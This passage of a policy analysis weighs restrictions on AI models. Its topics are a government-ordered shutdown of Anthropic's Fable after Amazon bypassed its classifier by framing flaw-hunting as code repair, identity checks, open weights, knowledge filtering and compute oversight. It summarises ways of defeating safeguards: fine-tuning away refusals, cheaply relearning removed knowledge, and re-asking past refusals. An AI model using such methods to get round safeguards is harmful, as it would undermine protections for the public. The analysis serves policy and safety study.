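1. Ask Anthropic first. Officials could have sent the company Amazon's report and given it 48 hours to respond. Almost nobody would have lost access, but the method would have stayed open for two more days. The danger in that depends on whether others knew the method or could easily find it, which is one of the four things Anthropic now proposes to score when it rates a jailbreak.

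2. Leave Mythos 5 alone. Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, while Mythos users had permission to work with fewer safeguards in the first place. Suspending them did nothing about the bypass. It could have guarded against an untrustworthy foreign partner or employee, but for the partners that the government exempted two weeks later, it is hard to see what the suspension gained.

3. Bar only the countries of concern. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The order also covered Canadians and Japanese. A narrower ban would have spared most foreign users, but it would have protected little, since Anthropic didn't offer Claude in China or Russia anyway and spies can connect through other countries.

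4. Allow time to build a nationality check. Anthropic could have gone on serving American businesses that vouched for their staff, and added other users as it verified them. This would have achieved what the order literally required, at much less cost to Americans. Foreigners would still have lost access.

5. Send all coding requests to Opus 4.8 for a while. Anthropic was already treating nearly all biology requests this way. Programmers would have had a weaker model, and everyone else could have kept Fable.

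6. Fix the classifier. This is how the episode ended, and it burdened users far less than a shutdown. It wasn't available on 12 June because Anthropic had not yet trained the new version.

The third and fourth options show a weakness in the order. An intelligence service is better equipped than almost anyone to obtain an American identity or steal an American's account, so a ban on foreigners would have stopped ordinary foreign users, such as Canadian accountants, more reliably than Russian spies. The shutdown kept spies out only by keeping everyone out, which the order did not require. The government should still count the burden of the shutdown against its order, because a company with no nationality check has little choice but to shut everyone out when such an order takes effect immediately.

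Routing all coding to Opus was the most promising immediate alternative to a shutdown. Amazon's method disguised a search for flaws as routine repair, so a filter that tried to separate the two could miss it. Detecting all code would be much easier. Routing might still have been less effective than a shutdown, because someone could try to disguise code as another kind of text, and Anthropic would have needed at least a little time to switch the filter on. The shutdown therefore passes the test if an alternative must be exactly as effective, but fails if the test allows any reasonable loss of effectiveness, unless officials had evidence of a much wider bypass than Anthropic describes.

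The government could answer that it had to act on an alarming report before it knew how bad the problem was. That would justify pausing Fable's coding abilities for a few days and then making a decision based on tests, but not blocking a novelist in Toronto for 18 days.

Officials were also using a law written for a different purpose. Export controls restrict access by nationality and destination, so an order under them will tend to do the same even when the problem is a faulty filter. Mayer Brown says Commerce used the tools it had, and notes that it could later publish a control specifying which technical features cause concern in any company's model. Officials could not have written such a general rule over a weekend, but it would give developers notice and treat competitors alike.

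The tool's legality is also doubtful. Fable's users send prompts and get answers, but never receive the model's weights or code. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce may argue that giving access is equivalent to releasing the model because of distillation, in which a rival copies much of a model's ability by training another model on huge numbers of its answers. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because, under export rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. On 23 June a legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

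Anthropic objected partly to the procedure. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts". It also warned that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, because no developer can rule such jailbreaks out. This is a strong argument against treating every bypass as grounds for a recall, but it would not apply to a bypass that opened up most of what Mythos can do.

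The classifier that ended the episode also needs justification. If Anthropic was right that much weaker models could do everything Amazon had shown, blocking Amazon's method removed almost no marginal risk, while programmers lost time to additional false alarms. Anthropic may have accepted that burden mainly to get its model back.

### The burdens of an identity check

A nationality check on 12 June would have spared Americans the shutdown, but identity checks burden everyone who wants access, including the overwhelming majority whom nobody wants to keep out. Howell (2026) makes this point in *Is Social Media Age-Gating Being Regulated Proportionately?* about laws that bar children from social media. Adults have to prove that they are not children, and depending on the method they may give up some privacy to do it. When a New Zealand parliamentary committee considered such a law, most of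 its members declared it proportionate to the seriousness of the harm without quantifying the burden on those affected.

Stored documents can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers who broke into a contractor's system might have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users. Many of those users had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age.

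For AI, the check may require some people to provide more than a photograph of a passport. A security consultant might have to name clients who expect confidentiality, and a start-up might have to describe its research to a company that is developing drug-design tools. Someone without an employer may have nothing suitable to show. A person who can pass the check may still choose a weaker model rather than put their name beside questions about toxins.

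These burdens are easier to justify for access to Mythos than for access to Fable. Passing the check for Mythos gives a small number of specialists an ability unavailable in the public version, and anyone who dislikes the terms can keep using Fable. If a government required the same check for Fable, hundreds of millions of people would have to identify themselves to keep access they already had.

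### Ashcroft and Paxton

American courts have compared identity checks with filters most directly in cases about pornography. *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) concerned the Child Online Protection Act. Under the Act, operators of commercial websites faced fines and up to six months in prison if they made sexual material harmful to minors available to children. Operators could defend themselves by showing that they had asked for a credit card or other proof of age.

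The U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to keep the law on hold while the case went back for trial. The majority preferred filtering software because parents could switch it on for a child, while adults could read what they liked without identifying themselves. Filters also worked on foreign websites, which American prosecutors could not easily reach. A commission set up by Congress had scored filters run by internet providers at 7.4 for effectiveness, compared with 5.5 for credit-card checks.

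Justice Breyer objected in dissent that filters were not really an alternative, because they already existed and children were still seeing pornography. In his view the majority was comparing the law with doing nothing, which is always less restrictive. The majority replied that Congress could do more to encourage parents to use filters.

The provider has to run an AI filter, because the person it is meant to stop controls the home computer. With that change, *Ashcroft* would require a government that ordered identity checks for an ordinary chatbot to prove that classifiers could not work as well. Breyer's objection would apply too, because Fable already had classifiers and Amazon's researchers got past them. The majority's reply would also apply, because the classifiers could be improved. The government in effect accepted that reply on 30 June, when it dropped its nationality rule after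 Anthropic had built a better filter.

The comparison gives a different result for Mythos. A filter barely restricts an adult who can switch it off, but a vaccine researcher can't switch off Fable's classifiers. For the researcher, the filter is more restrictive than the identity check, which removes it. *Ashcroft* is therefore a strong argument against making everyone identify themselves to use a safeguarded model, but a weak one against checking the few who want the safeguards removed.

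*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) would make identity checks much easier to defend. The Texas law in that case covers commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Visitors must prove they are adults, for instance with government ID, and whoever checks may not keep the identifying information. The majority reasoned that a state's power to keep such material from children includes checking ages, and that the burden on adults is only incidental. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, and the existence of filtering software didn't defeat the law.

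The reasoning depends on two things that an AI identity check may lack. The first is a group of people from whom the state may withhold the material. A state has an obvious interest in keeping help with nerve agents from would-be poisoners, but it is unsettled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers or a user's right to receive them. The second is a document that shows who belongs to the group, as a driving licence shows whether someone is over 18. No document shows whether someone intends to poison people.

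A check on applicants can be useful even if it can't detect intent. People are less likely to misuse an account that carries their real name, and a developer that bans someone can recognise them if they apply again. Proof that an applicant works in a registered laboratory is more useful, because it gives a plausible reason for the request and identifies an institution that can supervise the work. Nationality is much less informative, because very few Chinese citizens work for Chinese military intelligence and some of the people who work for it hold other passports.

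Even under *Paxton*, the June order would have been hard to defend as an identity check. An adult in Texas can gain access by showing a licence, but no document would have restored access to Fable for a Canadian or, for 18 days, for an American. That is closer to a ban, which is what the majority thought the 1998 law amounted to. A court might still have upheld the order, because judges often defer to the executive on national security, as they did in the material-support case.

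Neither decision binds a company that sets up its own check, but the Texas rule against keeping identity documents is worth copying. A university or an outside verification firm could examine an applicant's papers, delete them, and tell the developer only that the account belongs to a working virologist at a registered laboratory. A break-in at the developer would then expose less personal information. But if the account's user later made an alarming request, somebody would need to be able to identify them, so the university or firm would have to keep at least a name and release it only under conditions the applicant had agreed to beforehand.

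## Open weights and the removal of dangerous knowledge

Identity checks, classifiers and logs work only while somebody controls access to the model, and publishing the weights ends that control. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller set of text, and a short round of fine-tuning is usually enough to remove its refusals. The developer can't recall the copies, so it can't repair a safeguard that someone has broken. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible".

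Open weights reverse the usual order of a least-restrictive-means test. A developer that is unsure about a classifier can start with the lighter version and tighten it if misuse appears, but with open weights it must start with the heavier measure and can relax it later.

Withholding weights is a heavy burden, though. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so no provider sees or stores its patients' data. A business that keeps a model on its own servers also doesn't depend on a provider's decisions, so the 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 could not have affected it. Some research, including part of AISI's own safety work, needs the weights. Competition from open models also lowers prices. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, a task cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open Chinese model.

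Open weights offer criminals the same low price and privacy as other users. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a general conflict of this kind in AI law, where measures that spread power among more people can also make rules harder to enforce.

### Six ways to release a model

A developer has more choices than publishing the weights or keeping them secret. For most users, the burden rises roughly in this order:

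| Option | What users lose | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Nothing | Nothing |
| Release after testing | Some weeks of waiting | Nothing after release |
| Delayed or staged release | Private use and modification for some months | Everything until the weights are out, then nothing |
| Release with dangerous knowledge removed | Help with the removed subject | Nothing in the published copies |
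| Hosted access only | Private use, modification and inspection | Safeguards, prices and who has access |
| No release | The model | Everything |

Some users would rank these differently. A programmer would rather have a model without virology today than a complete one in three months.

Testers should remove a model's refusals before they measure what it can do, because an attacker could remove them too. Some open models rarely refuse anyway. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again.

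In a staged release, the developer first lets users send requests to a model it hosts, and publishes the weights later. Moonshot, another Chinese company, planned this for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It offered the model through its API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A developer could notice a glaring fault in those twelve days, but would hardly have time to learn how criminals would use the model.

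Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3 in August. In the company's own tests, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai gave the model only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that the company was holding back the weights while it finished its safety work.

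By mid-October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model in cybersecurity. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Z.ai's safety work evidently didn't prevent this. The delay was still worthwhile if the security partners used it to find and repair flaws, so a developer that stages a release should report how many flaws its partners repaired.

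### Filtering, unlearning and tamper resistance

A developer can also try to publish a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. Filtering deletes the relevant material from the training data. Unlearning is further training that removes knowledge of a subject from a trained model. Because anyone with the weights can try to teach the model that subject again, tamper-resistant training aims to make relearning slow.

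In *Deep Ignorance*, the best-known filtering experiment, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. They had an AI model list key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter deleted every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version added a classifier in the final phase to keep harmless documents that the term filter had flagged. Running that classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

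The researchers tested the models on questions about biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. Many of the questions were easy to guess. The longest of the four answers was correct 46% of the time, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder format, where a model couldn't compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

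O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of threat-related text. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a subject. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a company that adapted such a model to its own documents could restore the dangerous knowledge by accident. The filtered models did not acquire that knowledge when fine-tuned on the same Wikipedia text.

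Deleting whole documents from the training data also deletes their harmless parts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models. Restoring the medical knowledge after token filtering took 13 times as much text as restoring it after a leading unlearning method.

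In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. They removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model slightly worse at predicting some of the removed documents. At about one billion parameters, the suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone and 0.15 million for filtering plus unlearning. Suppression made retraining about 20 times as long as filtering alone did, but two million tokens is only the length of 15 to 20 books.

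These results are hard to reconcile. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted hundreds of millions of tokens of further training, while Glarou and Jaggi's caught up after 100,000. The models differ in size and subject. One team also scored answers to exam questions, while the other measured how well a model predicts medical text. *TamperBench* (2026) identifies this as a problem across the field, because researchers choose different attacks, threat models and measures. It offers a common set of nine attacks, which its developers tested on 21 open models.

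### Whether removal protects as well as withholding

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model protects much less than withholding the weights does when an attacker is able to fine-tune. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing power to undo that filter would cost less than $100. An attacker also needs suitable text, which may be the bigger obstacle. The dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack belongs to a collection that, with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. A truly dangerous dataset would probably take more expertise to produce.

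In some fields, the data removed from training is freely available. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, trained models that analyse proteins, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. This made the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but not in other proteins. Fine-tuning it on the missing sequences from a public database restored the lost performance for about $80.

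The loss was also uneven. In predictions about mutations, it mostly affected the family of viruses that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. If the filter had been meant to hinder work on pandemic flu, it would have been hard to justify even at the suitability step.

Filtering can't stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge either. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when the relevant passage was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from using the passage this way, but fine-tuning combined with supplied passages defeated every defence they tested.

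Removing dangerous knowledge should still hinder most amateurs, who lack the data or the skill to retrain a model. But they need neither once a capable person has restored the knowledge and posted the retrained model. Websites that host models could delete such versions, much as Kapoor and colleagues proposed a crackdown on image models tailored to making fake sexual pictures. Deleting them would make the removal of knowledge more effective, with little burden on other users.

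Hacking skills are probably harder to remove than biological knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts found in a small part of it. But finding a software flaw depends heavily on skill at reading code, which a developer can't remove without making the model useless to programmers.

How much removal hinders scientists depends on how close their work is to the removed subject. When Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge, their models did slightly worse on biology exams and no worse in other sciences. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, suppression raised their measure of question-answering error by 4.09 in medicine, 0.59 in biology and 0.16 in general subjects. Unlearning raised it more in biology, by 1.13.

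Removing dangerous knowledge from an open-weight model means a virologist can't use it for the subject they need. But a virology laboratory can restore the knowledge about as cheaply as an attacker can, and more easily, because it already has the papers. Since removal can be reversed, it protects less against attackers but also burdens virologists less.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to spare scientists that work. The researchers add small modules to a model during training, each of which learns one subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Deleting a module removes most of what the model knows about that subject. A developer could publish the model without its virology module and host the complete version for verified researchers. A single training run produces every version. In a test with five versions, this took a fifth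 of the compute needed to train a separate filtered model for each. The removed subjects were about as hard to relearn as subjects filtered out of the training data. However, the simulated attacker had only about 500,000 tokens of data for retraining the model, and the researchers expect partial recovery with more.

On a strict test, removing dangerous knowledge isn't an equally effective alternative to withholding a dangerous model. It makes more sense as an extra safeguard on a model the developer has good reason to publish anyway, because it costs little and most users will barely notice it.

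### What a few months' lead is worth

The case for withholding weights also depends on how soon someone else will publish a comparable model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models in general ability. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. AISI estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

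If the United States had banned the release of Ergo, anyone could still have downloaded Kimi, so the ban would have reduced risk only a little unless Ergo was unusually good at something dangerous. American companies and universities that wanted an open model would have had to use a weaker or foreign one.

A ban on the best open model would protect more, but only until a developer in another country caught up. If that took three months, the ban would prevent three months of misuse, while its burden would last as long as the ban did. A three-month delay would protect people just as well. A permanent ban by one country therefore fails the necessity step if developers elsewhere are going to release an equally capable model. An agreement among all the main producing countries could avoid this problem.

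Uren (2026) went further in June, arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models had made it pointless to debate who may use Mythos. That conclusion was premature. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out that month, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

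AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities from models without safeguards. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models stay six to seven months behind, they would match those two models in October or November, although AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

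A short gap weakens the case for a long restriction but strengthens the case for a brief one, because an extra month lengthens a three-month preparation period by a third and a ten-month one by only a tenth.

The extra time is useful only if defenders have something to repair. Software companies can patch their products, and in the Firefox case the developers could also shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would not burden users of open models. Defenses against a new pathogen take longer to develop. Even the first covid vaccines took most of a year, so a delay of a few months gives less protection. A developer has a better argument for offering only hosted access to a model that could help someone create a new pathogen, as long as no open model already gives the same help.

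### Monitoring instead of restriction

The U.S. government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it for the time being. In his executive order on AI, President Biden had asked for a report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department. In its July 2024 report, the NTIA judged open weights by their marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and stay ready to act, including by restricting some weights if necessary.

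This was a reasonable application of the test when the benefits of open models were plain and the added danger was mostly speculative. But monitoring is more limited for open models than for hosted ones, because if officials discover a danger after the weights are released, they can restrict only future models.

The open–closed gap partly makes up for this. The capabilities of today's closed models roughly predict those of open models three to seven months from now, so officials can test the closed models and decide what to do before comparable open models arrive.

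American policy has since become friendlier to open models. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to publish weights. CAISI continues to assess Chinese open models such as GLM-5.2. The proposals that would let officials block a dangerous release had not become law by early December 2026, and an American blocking order would be hard to enforce against Moonshot or Z.ai. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risks.

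### Weights and papers as protected speech

In the United States, a law against publishing weights would also face a free-speech challenge. The nearest precedent is a case from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code along with a paper, but the government treated encryption software as a military item and required a licence to export it. A trial court agreed with Bernstein in 1996 that his code was speech. An appeals panel also sided with him in 1999, but did not extend the protection to object code, the form of a program that only a machine reads. Neither ruling binds other courts.

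Mark and Scher, who want the government to restrict dangerous models, conclude in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Engineers write, read and discuss algorithms, but nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. Mark and Scher think weights resemble object code.

A developer could reply that weights, unlike most object code, exist to produce language. Mark and Scher accept that the text people create with a model is probably protected. Researchers also publish weights so that others can check and extend their work, which was much of Bernstein's reason for publishing Snuffle. Courts have not settled the question.

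Research papers have stronger protection. If officials classified an AI discovery and forbade its publication, they would impose a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. Under the standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government would have to show that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In a rare success for the government, a federal judge in 1979 stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A single leaked copy could likewise defeat a restraint on weights.

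Mark and Scher expect courts to be more lenient towards a licensing system for releases. The system would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. If the system were content-neutral, it would face only intermediate scrutiny, so the government would not have to use the least restrictive means. But a safety test that looks for bioweapon instructions concerns the content of a model's output, so a court might well apply strict scrutiny.

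A rule that let developers publish everything except dangerous virology would burden them less than a licensing requirement for every large model. But a court might examine the narrower rule more strictly because it singles out a subject, which could favour the more burdensome licensing law.

If strict scrutiny did apply to a ban on releasing weights, the government would have to explain why neither removal nor delay was good enough. It could cite the $80 repair as evidence that removal is inadequate. Delay would be harder to dismiss, because it could last until a comparable model was available anyway.

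## Oversight of computing power

Nobody can recall published weights, but a government can influence who has enough compute to train a powerful model. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) explains that this attracts regulators because compute is measurable, a few companies control much of it, and nobody can train the largest models without it. Unlike algorithms and weights, which are files anyone can copy, chips are physical goods that someone has to make, ship and power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market, so a rule covering these three companies would reach much of the compute that people rent.

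The same chips can train a chatbot, forecast the weather or screen drug candidates, and an order for 10,000 of them doesn't show which use the buyer intends. Curl and Rozenshtein note that preventive rules require lawmakers to predict harms, so they risk being too broad for a technology with so many uses. They compare a model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on what someone uses it for. A ban on selling chips to a country burdens even its hospitals and weather service, while a chatbot's refusal to discuss nerve agents burdens only the few people who ask about them. Curl and Rozenshtein add that preventive rules are most valuable when the harm is difficult to reverse.

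### A ladder of intrusiveness

Governments have many options short of a ban. From lightest to heaviest, they are roughly:

| Measure | What it reveals or prevents | What it misses | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of usage totals | How much compute each account uses, and when | Who the customer is and what the work is for | Cloud providers, slightly |
| Customer identification | Who rents the compute and who owns that company | Shell companies, stolen identities and the purpose of the work | Every customer who has to prove an identity |
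| Reporting of large training runs | That someone is training a model above a set size | Small models, divided runs and misuse of finished models | Developers of large models |
| Inspection of workloads | The code, the training data and the model | Work on private machines or under the customer's own encryption | Every customer with confidential data |
| Controls built into chips | Where a chip is and how much work it does; some designs could also block work | Older chips, foreign chips and successful tampering | Every buyer, including those nobody suspects |
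| Licences | Officials decide beforehand who gets chips | Smuggling, and buyers who misuse chips after approval | Sellers and buyers, who wait and may lose the sale |
| Bans | All legal sales to the people covered | Smuggling and chips made elsewhere | Everyone covered, whatever their intentions |

The order is approximate. A chip that reports which country it is in reveals less about a customer than an inspection of the customer's training data. A chip that stops working without official permission is more like a licence the buyer must keep renewing.

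Reports and identity checks let customers keep working. They can't replace a licence if the aim is to keep compute from someone, but they may be enough if the aim is to find out which models need testing. The EU's AI Act uses compute for the second purpose. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so needs the evaluations described earlier, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Those evaluations then provide the evidence for any restriction.

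The United States came close to adopting several of the lighter measures. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, since revoked, called for reports on very large training runs and computing clusters. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with malicious hacking. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses.

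### What the government may ask cloud providers to reveal

The 2024 proposal didn't explain how a cloud provider would know what a customer's model could do. The three big providers deliberately let customers hold their own encryption keys and use confidential computing, so that the providers can't read customers' data. Lu concludes that the U.S. government could probably demand objective usage figures from providers, but not the customer's encrypted content.

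The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the amendment didn't protect the phone numbers a person dials, because the caller gives them to the phone company, which records them for its own business. Lu argues that a cloud customer's usage logs and payment details are similar. Lu considers the customer's content different, because recent rulings give more protection to digital data and encrypting a file is like locking a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has disputed that comparison, arguing that encryption is like translating a text into another language, which has never stopped the police from reading it.

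The Fourth Amendment restricts private companies only when they act for the government. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to search for it. Appeals courts have therefore held that a company that chooses to scan its customers' files is not a government agent. A rule that required cloud providers to report dangerous training runs they already knew about would probably not make them government agents either. A court would be more likely to treat them as agents if the rule required them to search for such runs.

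Providers could also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose information that is factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome to supply. A report that a customer used 20,000 chips for 40 days would meet that standard, but courts might apply a stricter test to a report that the resulting model could help hackers, because that is a judgment.

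Lu thinks that forcing a provider to write a decryption tool would probably be unconstitutional compelled speech. The courts didn't settle this question in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to bypass the security on a gunman's iPhone, because the FBI got into the phone another way. Lu argues that a backdoor into every customer's data would fail strict scrutiny because it would expose everyone in order to find a few dangerous projects, and the people behind those projects could add their own encryption.

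The argument for allowing usage figures is the stronger half of this analysis. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and they could easily put a decryption tool in the second group. The Fourth Amendment also allows searches with a warrant, so even if Lu is right, officials with good evidence against one customer could still ask a judge for access to that customer's data.

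Foreign customers, whom the 2024 proposal covered, may have less protection. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A foreign company with data in an overseas data centre therefore might not be able to rely on the amendment. The American cloud provider could still make its own First Amendment argument.

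### Whether the lighter measures achieve the same aim

Lu acknowledges that compute oversight becomes less useful as regulators learn less. Suppose a government wants to know about every training run above 10²⁶ operations, the main threshold in Biden's order. A developer could split a run across four rented providers, using 3 × 10²⁵ operations at each. The total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, but no provider would see a run large enough to report.

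Spreading a training run over distant data centres slows it down because the chips constantly exchange results, though researchers keep finding ways to reduce the delay. A regulator could also ask for smaller usage totals and add them up by customer. If the developer is hiding, the regulator would need identity checks to link the four accounts. Even then, as Lu notes, the developer could use shell companies or stolen documents.

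A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year (an illustrative rate), a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in 3.3 years and fall below the original threshold. The regulator can lower the threshold, but will then cover many more developers, most of them harmless. This is tolerable if each developer only has to file a short report, but would be much worse if each had to wait for a licence.

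Some dangerous models may never need much compute. Lu cites a team that cut the training time of AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, from 11 days to 67 hours. Like AlphaFold, a more dangerous biological model of similar size would fall far below any threshold meant for the largest chatbots. A training threshold also doesn't detect someone who downloads a finished model and uses it for hacking.

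Usage figures and customer identities are reasonably good for finding the largest new models, but poor for finding every dangerous one. Inspecting workloads would catch some of the dangerous models they miss, such as a small one trained on virus sequences. But it would mainly catch careless people, because careful people could encrypt their work or do it on private machines. Customers who did neither would have to let an inspector see their confidential data.

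Routine inspection is unnecessary for testing the most powerful models before release, because the regulator can learn from a report that a large model is coming, and evaluators can then examine the model itself. For stopping small biological models, usage figures are less effective than inspection. A government could still use something less restrictive than inspecting everyone, such as a warrant for one customer's data or checks by the suppliers of dangerous biological materials.

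Chips could also do some of the reporting. Lu describes proposals for chips that measure how much work they have done and where, and for technology that shows a regulator only whether a user has complied. A developer who split a training run among four providers to avoid being reported would find it harder to avoid detection by such chips. However, chips already in use would lack this feature, and buyers would need proof that the new chips didn't send out any other information.

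### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) writes a least-restrictive-means test for compute into state law. Government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". These resources include hardware, software, algorithms and cryptography, so the act could apply to limits on AI models as well as chips.

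The act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order that "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means". This makes the necessity test part of the definition of the aim. Under a literal reading, preventing fraud would stop being a compelling interest once someone found a less restrictive way to do it. The legislature presumably meant to apply the ordinary test, under which the more restrictive measure would become unlawful.

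The definition also lists four interests that count as compelling:

- ensuring that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- preventing or stopping nuisances, such as noise, from data centres

A state lawyer could argue that the legislature, by listing these interests, had already decided that no less restrictive means would achieve them. A challenger would reply that each restriction must still be necessary and narrowly tailored. The infrastructure item has the same fault as "keeping prisoners clean-shaven", because it names a measure instead of an aim.

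An earlier version of the bill would have required shutdown capabilities for critical infrastructure that AI controls. The final act instead requires whoever uses the AI system to write a risk management policy after putting it into operation. This is less burdensome, but it is as effective as the shutdown requirement only if the policy provides a way to switch off a malfunctioning system.

The act is much narrower than its name suggests. It binds only state and local government bodies, so a cloud company can still refuse a customer and a developer can still restrict its model. It also expressly leaves federal law unchanged, so federal chip controls still apply in Montana. Even a state duty to report usage totals might fall outside the test, since the act covers measures that restrict "the common or intended use" of computing, and reporting doesn't obviously do that.

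The act also does not bind the legislature. It is an ordinary statute, so a later statute can override it or declare itself narrowly tailored. Its protection for "lawful purposes" is weak because the legislature decides what is lawful. Cities and state agencies can't change the act, so in practice it restrains them more than it restrains the legislature. A similar Ohio bill, HB 392, directs its main prohibition at local governments and state agencies.

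The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC)'s *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill for state lawmakers, copies the test and the definition from Montana's text but leaves out the duty to write a risk policy. New Hampshire lawmakers considered their own bill, HB 1124, in January 2026. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet businesses, testified for it, arguing that the rights to speak, innovate and own property now depend on the right to use technology. It also complained that regulators often demand "the unrealistic elimination of all risk", and that the cost of complying can amount to a ban.

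A strict least-restrictive-means test is an odd remedy for NetChoice's complaint that small gains in safety don't justify large burdens. Judging that requires balancing, and the Montana test has no separate balancing step. As the example of the two classifiers showed, a literal necessity step lets a very burdensome rule survive if it removes slightly more risk than every alternative. American courts applying strict scrutiny may strike down most restrictions anyway, but they would then strike down good safety rules along with bad ones.

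### The November 2026 chip rule

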